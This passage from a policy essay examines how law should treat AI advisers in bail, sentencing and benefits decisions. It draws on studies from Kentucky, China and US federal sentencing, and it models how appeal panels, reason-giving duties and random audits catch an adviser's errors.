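They also show that the best cut-off for advice is generally not the best cut-off for a decision. In their worked example, the official and the algorithm hold equally useful information. If the official feels no penalty, the algorithm should recommend the safe action when its own risk estimate passes 50 per cent, because she will allow for the relative harms herself. If the algorithm decided alone, it should detain at 20 per cent, as in the bail hearing. An agency that made a well-designed advisory algorithm binding without changing its cut-off could therefore release many people whom the legislature would want detained.

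### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In Kentucky, a court employee scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist mostly about criminal history, then telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. The employee could tell the judge whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. Until June 2011, the score did not come with a recommendation.

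House Bill 463 then took effect, after a decade of sharp growth in the number of people behind bars. It required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could still require money bail if she gave a reason, but a few words over the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough. This was close to a follow-or-explain rule, with a minimal duty to explain.

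Albright used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The checklist stayed the same, so a defendant would have received the same score before and after the law. But from June 2011, every defendant with 13 points or fewer had a recommendation for leniency, and none with 14 or more did. Albright compared the treatment of defendants just below and just above that line, and measured how much the difference grew after the law took effect. Because she subtracted the earlier difference, her result leaves out the effect of the labels "moderate" and "high", which judges could already hear before the law.

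The law had also made the risk level a compulsory part of the call, so some judges may have been responding to hearing the level for the first time rather than to the recommendation. Albright estimated from the line between low and moderate risk, where the labels differ but the recommendation does not, that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she found that the recommendation had raised lenient decisions near the upper line by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 per cent of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, this was an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

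The effect also appeared where the score could have added little to what the judge already knew. Among people with no risk factors who were arrested for a misdemeanour, judges were lenient in 66 per cent of cases before the new law, which raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can protect judges from blame. If a man commits a crime after a judge releases him, the judge can say she followed the legislature's recommendation. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail set for a man who went on to kill did not match his risk assessment.

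Her results are strong evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. A judge who respected the legislature's wishes, or who found it easier to agree, would have behaved the same way. The study also counts only lenient decisions, and does not measure whether the additional lenient decisions led to more crime or missed court dates.

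Judges kept a good deal of freedom and still went against the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent. The legislature had used the risk scores to ask for a large change in policy, since the recommendation covered about 90 per cent of all defendants. Albright calculates that a cut-off at 4 points on the risk score, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing.

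Albright also describes David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the agency stopped its algorithm from recommending release. The agency changed the algorithm's predictions at the same time, so the fall may not be due to removing the recommendations alone.

### China's reported duty to consult AI

In July 2022, news reports said that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. This would have been by far the largest follow-or-explain rule for AI. Chen's South China Morning Post story, *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reported that AI now had a role in every verdict. It drew on a paper by the director of the supreme court's information centre and his colleagues.

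*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes software that recommends laws and similar cases, helps draft documents and corrects errors in judgments. The paper calls all of this assistance. Neither the English nor the Chinese version mentions a duty to consult the software or explain a rejection.

Later official policy instead leaves decisions to judges. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued that December, forbid AI to decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and the person who decides remains responsible. Users may also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time, which is incompatible with a duty to consult it in every case. Caixin's *Two Sessions*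 (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

Chinese judges must look up earlier cases in some situations, which may explain some of the confusion. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) summarises July 2020 guidance that requires a search, for example, when the legal principles are unclear or a court leader asks for one. If a party relies on one of the supreme court's official Guiding Cases, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. For other precedents, the judge may respond in some other way.

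Susan Finder, who follows the court closely, expected that judges would often respond orally to reduce their own risk under a system that holds them responsible for their decisions. She also noted in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020) that the judge's report on the search goes into the case file, while trial reports are closed to the parties and their lawyers.

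In May 2024 the supreme court went further, with rules translated in National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024). Judges must search a national case database whenever they hear a case and must decide with reference to similar cases in it. If a party cites a case from the database, the judge must respond to it in the judgment. Courts are also evaluated partly on how they use the database. These rules come close to what the newspapers had described two years earlier, but they concern past judgments by human judges, not an AI's recommendation for the case at hand.

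### Alerts to a judge's superiors

A precedent becomes more like a recommendation when software picks it. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* uses fieldwork and court documents to describe how this works in Chinese courts. Judges must consult similar cases that an algorithm has selected, and the system flags a draft judgment that diverges from them or from internal guidelines. Some systems also propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leaders before proceeding. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe software that drafts entire judgments.

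Luo's account shows that the practice exists, but he does not report how many courts work this way or how often leaders refuse a departure. The practice also conflicts less with official policy than it first appears to. The Opinions that let judges decline AI assistance also encourage courts to develop warnings of deviant judgments, which they classify as court management. A judge may therefore be free to ignore the AI's advice but still have to answer for a judgment that triggers a warning. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026), the report in which Zhang called AI auxiliary also highlighted a unified platform that allows supervision of every case from start to finish.

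A judge whose superiors can block her from departing from a recommendation is under much more pressure than one who only has to give written reasons. The arrangement affects her much as a deference rule would. But the superiors who can release her from the recommendation also influence her career, and the defendant has no right to bring the matter before them.

### Shanghai's "206" system

In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) studied Shanghai's "206" system, which assists prosecutors and judges from the decision to detain a suspect through to the sentence. The system, trained on past verdicts, uses more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him, to find similar cases and suggest a sentence. Prosecutors may show the prediction to a suspect when they negotiate a guilty plea. In 87 per cent of criminal cases in China,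 the accused now pleads guilty in return for leniency.

Using data from the city's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with the system's help, compared with 65.6 per cent of those recommended without it.

The higher acceptance rate means that judges agreed with prosecutors more often, but the sentences may still have been wrong. A system trained on past verdicts learns what sentences judges usually impose. A prosecutor who asks for the usual sentence will usually get it, even if judges have been too harsh for years. Judges can also use the system, so some may have agreed with a figure it had already shown them. If prosecutors used the system mostly in routine cases, those cases would have been quicker and less contentious anyway.

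Later events also cannot reveal the correct sentence for a theft, whereas a bail prediction can be checked against whether the defendant comes to court. *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu, 2025), the journal article on the same research, lists the accuracy of the system's outputs among its critical challenges.

Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the system's figure first had great difficulty moving away from it, even when the facts of the case called for a different sentence. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to the first number they see. Anchoring differs from the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model because it changes a judge's own view of the right sentence, whereas a judge who fears blame follows a recommendation she knows she disagrees with. A promise not to punish departures might free a judge who fears blame,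 but it would not reduce anchoring.

A duty to give reasons would not help against anchoring either, because an official who has come to agree with the system's recommendation has no disagreement to explain. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, and that the defence be given access to the system. At present defence lawyers cannot use it or challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it. An official anchored to a wrong figure is unlikely to notice the error, and defence lawyers, who have the most reason to look for it, cannot see the figure.

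### The federal sentencing guidelines

The longest test of rules that limit discretion in this way was in US federal sentencing and involved no AI. From November 1987, judges had to give each offence a level from 1 to 43 and place the defendant in one of six categories of criminal history. A table then gave a range of months in prison for that combination. The top of the range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever was greater.

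The range had the legal force of a presumption. The judge had to sentence within it unless the case had some feature that the Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, had not adequately considered. If she departed from the range, she had to give specific reasons, and the prosecution could appeal a lower sentence or the defendant a higher one.

How strictly the federal sentencing guidelines bound trial judges depended partly on the appeal courts. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to uphold a departure from the guidelines unless the trial judge had abused her discretion. Congress came to believe that judges were departing too often, and in 2003 it instructed appeal courts to decide afresh whether a departure was justified.

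That regime lasted less than two years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the maximum sentence. To remedy this, the Court made the guidelines advisory, in effect turning a presumption into a follow-or-explain rule. Judges must still calculate the range and explain any sentence outside it, but appeal courts review only whether the sentence is reasonable.

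Judges used the freedom gradually. According to the Sentencing Commission's statistics, about seven in ten sentences fell within the range shortly before *Booker*, and fewer than half did a decade later. Prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences, often to reward defendants who had cooperated, so the figures overstate how often judges disagreed with the guidelines.

Congress wanted the guidelines to reduce individual judges' influence on sentences, and to some extent they did. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges who handled similar sets of cases. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. In the guidelines' early years, the difference was about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months.

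In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Crystal Yang, a co-author of the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, used records of almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges doubled after *Booker*. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding version. Habits formed under a binding rule can apparently outlast it, so the first few years after a legislature relaxes such a rule may be a poor guide to how officials will later use their discretion.

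The evidence on race is less clear. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) found no sign that *Booker* had widened the gap between Black and white defendants, while *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found that the gap had widened modestly. Starr and Rehavi traced much of the gap to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence. Tying judges to a formula gives power to whoever supplies the inputs, and in Shanghai, too, prosecutors enter the details of the case.

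Making sentences more consistent did not necessarily make them better. For years the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder cocaine, which meant much longer sentences for crack defendants, most of whom were Black. The Sentencing Commission itself came to consider the ratio unjustified. The Supreme Court confirmed that judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the ratio only in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), after the guidelines had become advisory. While the guidelines were binding, the same error affected thousands of sentences, and judges who recognised it had no clear authority to correct it.

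Errors in a recommendation can affect decisions even when the recommendation is only advisory. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on state sentencing guidelines, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still shifted the sentences judges imposed.

### What a duty to give reasons achieves

A duty to give reasons makes every override more work, whether the override is right or wrong. If it discourages both kinds equally, it reduces errors only where officials' overrides were adding more errors than they corrected. In the earlier invented example, overrides raised the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,600, and halving both kinds would cut that to 1,300. But if better officials had corrected 600 of the original 1,000 errors and added only 200 new ones, leaving 600, halving their overrides would raise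 the total to 800.

It could do better than that if bad overrides are harder to justify on paper than good ones, and some probably are. A judge might hesitate to write that she jailed a man because he had no telephone number. But the hotline worker who doubts a low score because of how a caller sounded may also struggle to put her reason into words, and she may be right. The studies of Kentucky, China and the federal guidelines do not measure which effect is larger, so an agency would have to test the duty on its own officials.

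The more dependable benefit is a record of why judges depart from the algorithm's recommendation. If judges write down their reasons, an auditor can group the departures by reason and check which reasons predict anything. The agency can then add the useful ones to the algorithm's data and warn officials about the rest. The reasons have to be specific for this to work. "Flight risk" satisfied the law in Kentucky, but an auditor could not learn from it what the judge had noticed.

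It also matters who reads the reasons. A federal judge in the United States explains a sentence in open court, and an independent appeal court can review it, so a departure is exposed to criticism but still takes effect. Under the system that Luo describes, the judge must explain a departure to her own superiors before she may proceed, so a superior can stop a correct departure before anyone outside the court knows about it.

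Even a well-designed duty produces a one-sided record, because an official who follows the recommendation has nothing to explain. If she disagreed but followed it to avoid an argument, the file looks the same as if she had agreed. The agency could learn more by asking officials, in a random sample of cases, to record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, much as Wu and Lin propose for judges. It could then count how often officials changed their minds after seeing the recommendation and, where later events allow a check, how often they had been right the first time.

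## How an appeal panel would find and correct errors

Under a deference rule, an official who disagrees with the AI adviser still has to sign the order, so only the appeal panel can correct mistakes. The panel can correct only the mistakes that somebody brings to it. It will also reverse some recommendations that were right, so it reduces errors overall only if it corrects more than it adds.

### Errors before and after appeals

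Let e be the adviser's error rate, a1 the share of its wrong decisions that someone appeals, and a2 the share of its right decisions that someone appeals. Let r be the chance that the panel reverses a wrong decision on appeal, and w the chance that it reverses a right one. The error rate after appeals is

e(1 − a1 × r) + (1 − e) × a2 × w.

The first term counts the errors that remain because nobody appealed or the panel upheld them, and the second counts the correct decisions that the panel overturns.

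In an invented example, an adviser decides 10,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, making 500 errors. People appeal 40 per cent of the wrong decisions (200) and 5 per cent of the right ones (475). The panel reverses 70 per cent of the wrong decisions it hears, which corrects 140 errors, and 10 per cent of the right ones, which introduces about 48 new errors. Total errors fall from 500 to about 408.

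Now suppose the adviser improves until it is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, making 50 errors. The panel corrects 14 of them. But people still appeal almost 500 correct decisions, and the panel wrongly overturns about 50 of those, so total errors rise from 50 to about 86.

The panel is as skilled as before, but only 4 per cent of its appeals now concern a wrong decision, down from 30 per cent. The panel helps only if r / w is greater than ((1 − e) / e) × (a2 / a1). With the less accurate adviser, it had to be about 2.4 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. With the more accurate adviser, it has to be about 25 times as likely, but in the example it is only seven times as likely. If it still reverses 70 per cent of wrong decisions, it must reverse fewer than about 2.8 per cent of right ones to help.

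Officials who override an accurate AI face the same problem, but the panel has an advantage over them because, in this example, wrong decisions are eight times as likely as right ones to reach it. At these rates of appeal and reversal, the panel still adds more errors than it corrects once the adviser's error rate drops below about 1.75 per cent. This count treats all errors as equal, so a legislature that considers needless detention much worse than mistaken release might accept the 86 errors if most of the panel's own mistakes were releases.

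### Who may appeal

Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) explains appeals as a way to use what the losing party knows. People who lost because of a mistake often know it, and they appeal more often than people who lost rightly. The higher tribunal therefore hears only a fraction of cases, and mistakes are more common in that fraction. Shavell argues that money can therefore be better spent on appeals than on improving every trial.

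Without this selection, the panel in the invented example would add more errors than it removed. If the same panel reviewed all 10,000 decisions of the less accurate adviser, it would correct 350 of the 500 errors but overturn 950 right decisions, leaving 1,100 errors.

Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives a condition under which everyone who has suffered an error appeals and nobody else does. Appealing must be worth more than it costs for people who have suffered an error, and less than it costs for people who have not. If appealing is worthwhile for everybody, a fee can deter those who have not suffered an error. If it is too expensive for everybody, a subsidy can make it worthwhile only for those who have.

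Suppose that release before trial is worth $1,000 to a man in jail. With the panel above, an appeal is worth $700 to him if his detention is a mistake and $100 if it is not. If appealing costs him $50 in time and trouble, he will appeal either way, and a fee of between $50 and $650 would deter only the men whom the court rightly detained. If he needs a lawyer who charges $900, he will not appeal even if his detention is a mistake. A subsidy of between $200 and $800 would lead him to appeal if it is a mistake, but not otherwise.

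In practice, people would pay different amounts for their freedom, and a fee that deters a rich man with a weak case may also stop a poor man with a strong one. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concludes that there are substantial obstacles to using such fees, partly because the authorities lack the information to set them. The example also assumes that the man knows whether the recommendation was wrong. He can recognize an old address in his file, but he may not know that the adviser treated a shelter as no address at all. If the panel cannot tell strong appeals from weak ones, a man with a weak case has as much reason to appeal as anyone, so a less accurate panel also attracts weaker appeals.

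Edward Schwartz objected that Shavell's model lets litigants choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach the trial court as fixed. He also questioned its assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the appeal itself. Shavell replied that lawyers would consider it improper, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. A panel could be tempted to draw the inference, since the chance that the less accurate adviser was wrong is 5 per cent overall but 30 per cent when someone appeals. But if panels treated an appeal as evidence of error, people with weak cases would appeal more, and the evidence would lose its value.

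AI may weaken the selection by making appeals very easy to write. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, raise a similar worry about bots that flood agencies with comments on proposed rules. In the example with 500 errors, suppose that AI drafting raises the share of right decisions that are appealed from 5 to 20 per cent. If the share of wrong decisions that are appealed stays at 40 per cent, the panel leaves 550 errors. If that share doubles to 80 per cent, the panel leaves 410. Easier drafting would therefore do little harm if it mainly helped people with good cases who cannot write them down.

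If the law also lets the official refer cases to the panel, she can raise mistakes that the person affected has not noticed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a similar procedure in which a person and an AI decide a case independently, and a second person settles it if they disagree. On six sets of earlier data, including predictions of rearrest, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

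Berger and colleagues found that the procedure beats both the AI alone and a human majority only when people and AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time and everyone's errors are independent, the procedure beats the AI only if the AI is right less than about 84 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the procedure would reduce accuracy to 89 per cent. An official's referral is therefore a good reason for the panel to look at a case, but overruling a very accurate AI should require more than one other person to agree with the official.

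Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of reversal leads judges to make better decisions. An AI adviser has no career to protect, and the official who signs its recommendation is required to follow it, so the threat would have to reach whoever maintains the system. A contract could do this by cutting the supplier's payment each time the panel reverses a recommendation. The supplier would then have reason to fix faults, but also to train the adviser to recommend whatever the panel tends to accept, even when the panel is wrong.

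### Whether the decision waits

If an appeal automatically suspends the decision, people have a reason to appeal just to delay it. Someone whose benefit the agency rightly stopped gets several more weeks of payments by appealing, even if he is certain to lose. If the decision takes effect at once, people with weak cases have less to gain from appealing, but those with strong cases are harmed while they wait.

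Whether to suspend decisions during an appeal depends partly on what share of appeals are justified. In the example, 30 per cent of appeals against the less accurate adviser concern a wrong decision. Automatic suspension then reduces expected harm if enforcing a wrong decision for a week does at least 2.4 times as much harm as delaying a right one for a week. With the more accurate adviser, enforcing the wrong decision would have to do about 25 times as much harm. A wrongful eviction might meet that test, since the family may never get the flat back, while a benefit cut that the agency can repay with interest might not.

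A quick first look at each appeal would reduce the problem. Shavell's 2010 article compares full appeals with a preliminary review in which the court decides whether to hear the case. In his example, a full appeal costs everyone involved a total of $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review shows whether the chance of reversal is 10 or 90 per cent. If an appellant starts with a 25 per cent chance, a full appeal costs $100,000 for an expected gain of only $62,500. A preliminary review would eliminate most such cases for $20,000 each, and its expected gain exceeds its expected cost, including any full appeals that follow, by about $3,400.

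On these figures, society should hear no appeal with less than about a 23 per cent chance of success, screen those between 23 and 69 per cent, and give stronger cases a full hearing immediately. Shavell would let appellants choose between screening and an immediate full hearing, because they know most about their own chances. About three-quarters of American appeals fail, and he suspects that many of those appellants would have chosen screening, which is cheaper.

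For bail, a single panel member could take this first look within hours and release the defendant if the appeal seemed strong. But when only 4 per cent of appeals concern a wrong decision, a screener who gets used to rejecting them will probably reject some valid ones too.

### What the panel sees

A person cannot challenge a recommendation without knowing that it exists. Landau and colleagues, whose proposals followed a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates, would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has helped decide their case. The notice would have to be clear enough for people to understand what they would need to show in a challenge. Agencies would also have to keep every version of the system, so that the same inputs produce the same output when someone challenges a decision.

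Landau and colleagues also hold that a person must be able to raise legally relevant matters that the system did not consider. For example, if the law asks whether a treatment is medically necessary, meeting the system's list of criteria cannot be the only way to prove it. This is especially important under a deference rule, because only the panel can act on what the system left out.

With a stored version of the AI adviser, the panel could change one fact and run the case again. For example, if the adviser recommended detaining a man listed as homeless, the panel could add his sister's offer of a room to the file. If the adviser then recommends release, the mistake was in the data. If it still recommends detention, the panel has to decide whether the adviser gives a stable address too little weight.

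It is less clear whether panel members should see the recommendation first. The prosecutors in Shanghai who saw the system's figure before forming their own view found it hard to depart from it. Each member could instead write down a provisional decision before reading the recommendation and its explanation. But where only two results are possible, members can work out the recommendation from who is appealing. For example, if the person seeking release appeals, they can infer that the recommendation was against release.

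The agency could hide this by mixing appeals with cases that nobody had appealed and giving members all the files in the same format. It could also include some files with planted errors. Members would not know which kind of file they were reading, and their answers would let the agency estimate r and w, which it needs to tell whether the panel is doing any good.

### How sure the panel must be

The standard of review changes both r and w. A panel that decides every appeal afresh will correct more errors, but also make more of its own, than one that intervenes only for clear error. Suppose that a clear-error standard lowers r in the example from 70 to 40 per cent, and w from 10 to 1 per cent. With the less accurate adviser, the panel leaves 425 errors, compared with 408 when it decides afresh. With the more accurate one, it leaves 47 instead of 86. So a legislature might begin by having the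 panel decide appeals afresh, and move towards a clear-error standard as the adviser improves.

The standard could also depend on the error the appellant alleges. Landau and colleagues list several sources of error, such as false data about the person, software that misstates the law, and biased training data, and note that a tool that estimates probabilities will make some errors even when everything works as intended. A panel can check an address or read a statute at least as well as the adviser, so it has little reason to defer on those points. It has much more reason to defer on whether a man's risk is 15 or 25 per cent, because a long record of cases is more useful than a hearing for estimating that.

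The law must also define what counts as an error. Landau and colleagues use the terms of American administrative law, under which a decision is wrong if, for example, it is arbitrary, lacks substantial evidence or exceeds what the statute allows. An accurate forecast can still fail this test if it rests on something the law forbids the court to consider. A man released at a 15 per cent risk may also commit a burglary even if nobody made a mistake. The panel therefore has to ask whether a sound assessment of the available facts would have led to a different recommendation.

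The number of votes needed to overrule has a similar effect to the standard of review. Under Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than any one member if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If three such members are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right in 78 per cent. With five members, it is right in 84 per cent.

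The following table applies this to the invented example. It assumes that each member alone would reverse 70 per cent of wrong decisions and 10 per cent of right ones, and that the members err independently.

| Votes needed to overrule | Wrong decisions reversed on appeal | Right decisions reversed on appeal | Final errors if the adviser made 500 | Final errors if the adviser made 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
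| One member sitting alone | 70% | 10% | 408 | 86 |
| Two of three | 78% | 2.8% | 357 | 48 |
| Three of three | 34% | 0.1% | 432 | 44 |

A simple majority works best with the less accurate adviser. With the more accurate one, unanimity works slightly better, because it almost eliminates the panel's own mistakes. In both cases, three independent members voting by majority do considerably better than one.

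It is hard, however, to make panel members independent of one another. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, like the members of many expert panels, vote on the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting does not solve this, because people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

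An explanation written by the AI adviser is evidence of this kind. Suppose it helps in 80 per cent of appeals, and each member is right 80 per cent of the time in those. In the other 20 per cent it is persuasive but wrong, and each member is right only 30 per cent of the time. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of three is right in 76 per cent of appeals instead of 78, and even an enormous panel could not exceed 80 per cent. When the explanation is wrong, the majority is right only 22 per cent of the time, which is worse than one member alone. If all three simply adopt the explanation's conclusion, the panel is no more accurate than a single member would be.

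Adding members does little to help. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth no more than about ten independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, no committee is worth more than two.

Giving the members different evidence would be more useful. One could interview the appellant, another could check the original records, and a third could study the adviser's explanation. Each would record a vote before meeting to discuss the case. Discussion lets members learn what the others found, but it also makes their errors more alike. The agency should therefore keep the earlier votes to see whether discussion improves the panel's decisions.

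### Attention and skill

So far r and w have been fixed, but people may check less carefully when they expect the AI to be right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from real people whose mathematical skills an international survey had measured, so he could tell which assessments were correct. One group of recruiters had help from an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time, another had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, and both groups knew how accurate their AI was. Other groups had a perfect AI or no AI at all.

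Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI less often than those with the 85 per cent AI. They also made somewhat better assessments, but this difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence, not in the count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. The advantage of the weaker AI came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to think for themselves.

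Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people check only when the AI leaves them enough doubt to make it worthwhile. If a reviewer dislikes checking as much as a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, she stops checking once she is more than 90 per cent sure. A better AI makes her that sure more often, and she then misses its remaining errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people checking facts online made less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. But the same people gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information, so a reviewer can be both careless and too ready to disagree with the AI.

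A panel should be more alert than Dell'Acqua's recruiters, because every appeal comes with reasons for thinking the adviser was wrong. Studies in which reviewers had no such reasons show that they can miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. With those values for r and w, the panel in the example would reduce 500 errors to only about 460. The experts also seldom changed their own ratings after noticing that the AI was wrong, so a panel member who spots an error may still not act on it.

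Rewarding accuracy becomes expensive as errors become rare. Suppose it takes a reviewer $10 worth of effort to check a file properly, and the agency pays her a bonus for each error she finds. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $200 if one file in 20 contains an error, and at least $2,000 if one in 200 does. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that found this pattern. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Planted errors would help too, because the agency could keep them common enough for a smaller bonus to make checking worthwhile.

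A second AI might make the panel's work easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing requests for judgment against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers without the tool did worse than the tool on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes and did better than the tool alone on most requirements. But a second AI protects the panel only if its mistakes differ from the adviser's. If leading models share the same biases, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out, choosing a different supplier does not restore diversity.

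The panel will eventually need new members, and they will need somewhere to learn the work. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how a profession could lose its expertise. It argues that once AI diagnoses better than doctors, malpractice law will push hospitals to use it, because a doctor who wrongly overrode the AI would be very hard to defend. Hospitals would then need fewer specialists, students would choose other fields, and after some years few people could tell whether the AI was still right.

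This could stop the AI from improving as well. Specialists usually have to label thousands of images from a sharper scanner before an AI can learn to read them. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that companies would keep enough doctors in practice for this, because scanners stay in service for more than a decade. A deference rule would create the same problem whenever the law or the population changed and the agency needed experienced officials to identify the right decisions.

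*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need to keep their skill. It assumes that they gain skill by working through cases where the AI fails and lose it when they sit cases out. If the AI's failure rate is p, and people gain k times as much from working through a failure as they lose by sitting out a case, they must work on 1 / (1 + k × p) of all cases. If k is 20, an illustrative value, they must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 5 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent when it fails 0.5 per cent of the time. The required share is lower if people also learn from checking correct results, but it still rises as the AI improves.

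If this is even roughly right, leaving one case in twenty to officials, as suggested earlier for testing the adviser, would not be enough to train a panel. The agency could give trainees a much higher proportion of past errors and difficult cases, as flight simulators do for pilots, and have them decide each one before they see the AI's answer. To preserve expertise, Froomkin and colleagues would change malpractice law to require that doctors take a meaningful part in diagnosis, and they accept that this would give up some of the savings from AI.

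### Errors that appeals miss

A panel that hears one case at a time can correct the same mistake for years without recognising that it recurs. Suppose the AI treats everyone who lives in a shelter as having no address, so it wrongly recommends detention for 200 of 10,000 defendants. If 40 per cent of them appeal and the panel reverses 70 per cent of those decisions, 56 people are released and 144 stay in jail. The next 10,000 cases bring another 200 mistakes. Different members hear the appeals, and each may conclude that the AI got one unusual case wrong.

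Appellants have little reason to look for a pattern of errors. Shavell notes in his 2010 article that an appellant's gain from a reversal can differ from society's. A man who wins his release has no use for evidence that the AI adviser made the same mistake about 199 other people. Some victims, like the children in Allegheny County whose risk scores were wrongly low, may not know that there was a decision.

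Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the number and subject of the challenges they receive, since a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. This would help with the shelters if clerks recorded the reason for each appeal and someone compared the reasons. But a low rate may mean either that the adviser is accurate or that people do not recognise its mistakes.

Random audits can tell these apart. An auditor draws cases at random from the whole caseload, including those that nobody appealed, and examines each one as if it were an appeal. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of an error, the auditor needs a sample size of about three divided by the error's frequency. The shelter error affects 2 per cent of cases, so 150 files are enough. For an error that affects 0.2 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,500. If auditors recognise only 70 per cent of the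 errors they review, they need about 214 files instead of 150 to have the same chance of finding the shelter error.

Audits and appeals find different errors. An appeal can reveal a rare mistake that badly harms one person, if that person knows about it. The person also bears the expense of finding it. An audit can find mistakes that nobody would report, but auditing is expensive when those mistakes are rare. An agency could reduce the cost by sampling more heavily from groups that seldom appeal, or from recommendations that favour the person concerned.

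Another option is to let an AI choose which cases to check, but it will miss cases with errors it cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-benefit payments. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, checking only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews, which also covered cases the AI had not flagged, raised the number to 27.

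Froomkin and colleagues consider other ways to keep one system's mistakes detectable. A control group of patients treated without AI would provide a comparison, but if the AI is better, that group would receive worse care. They are somewhat more hopeful about running several AIs with different designs, as weather forecasters do with their models, although the market may not support several suppliers. An agency that could afford two advisers could give legal force to only one, run the other in the background, and send a sample of their disagreements to the auditor along with the random cases.

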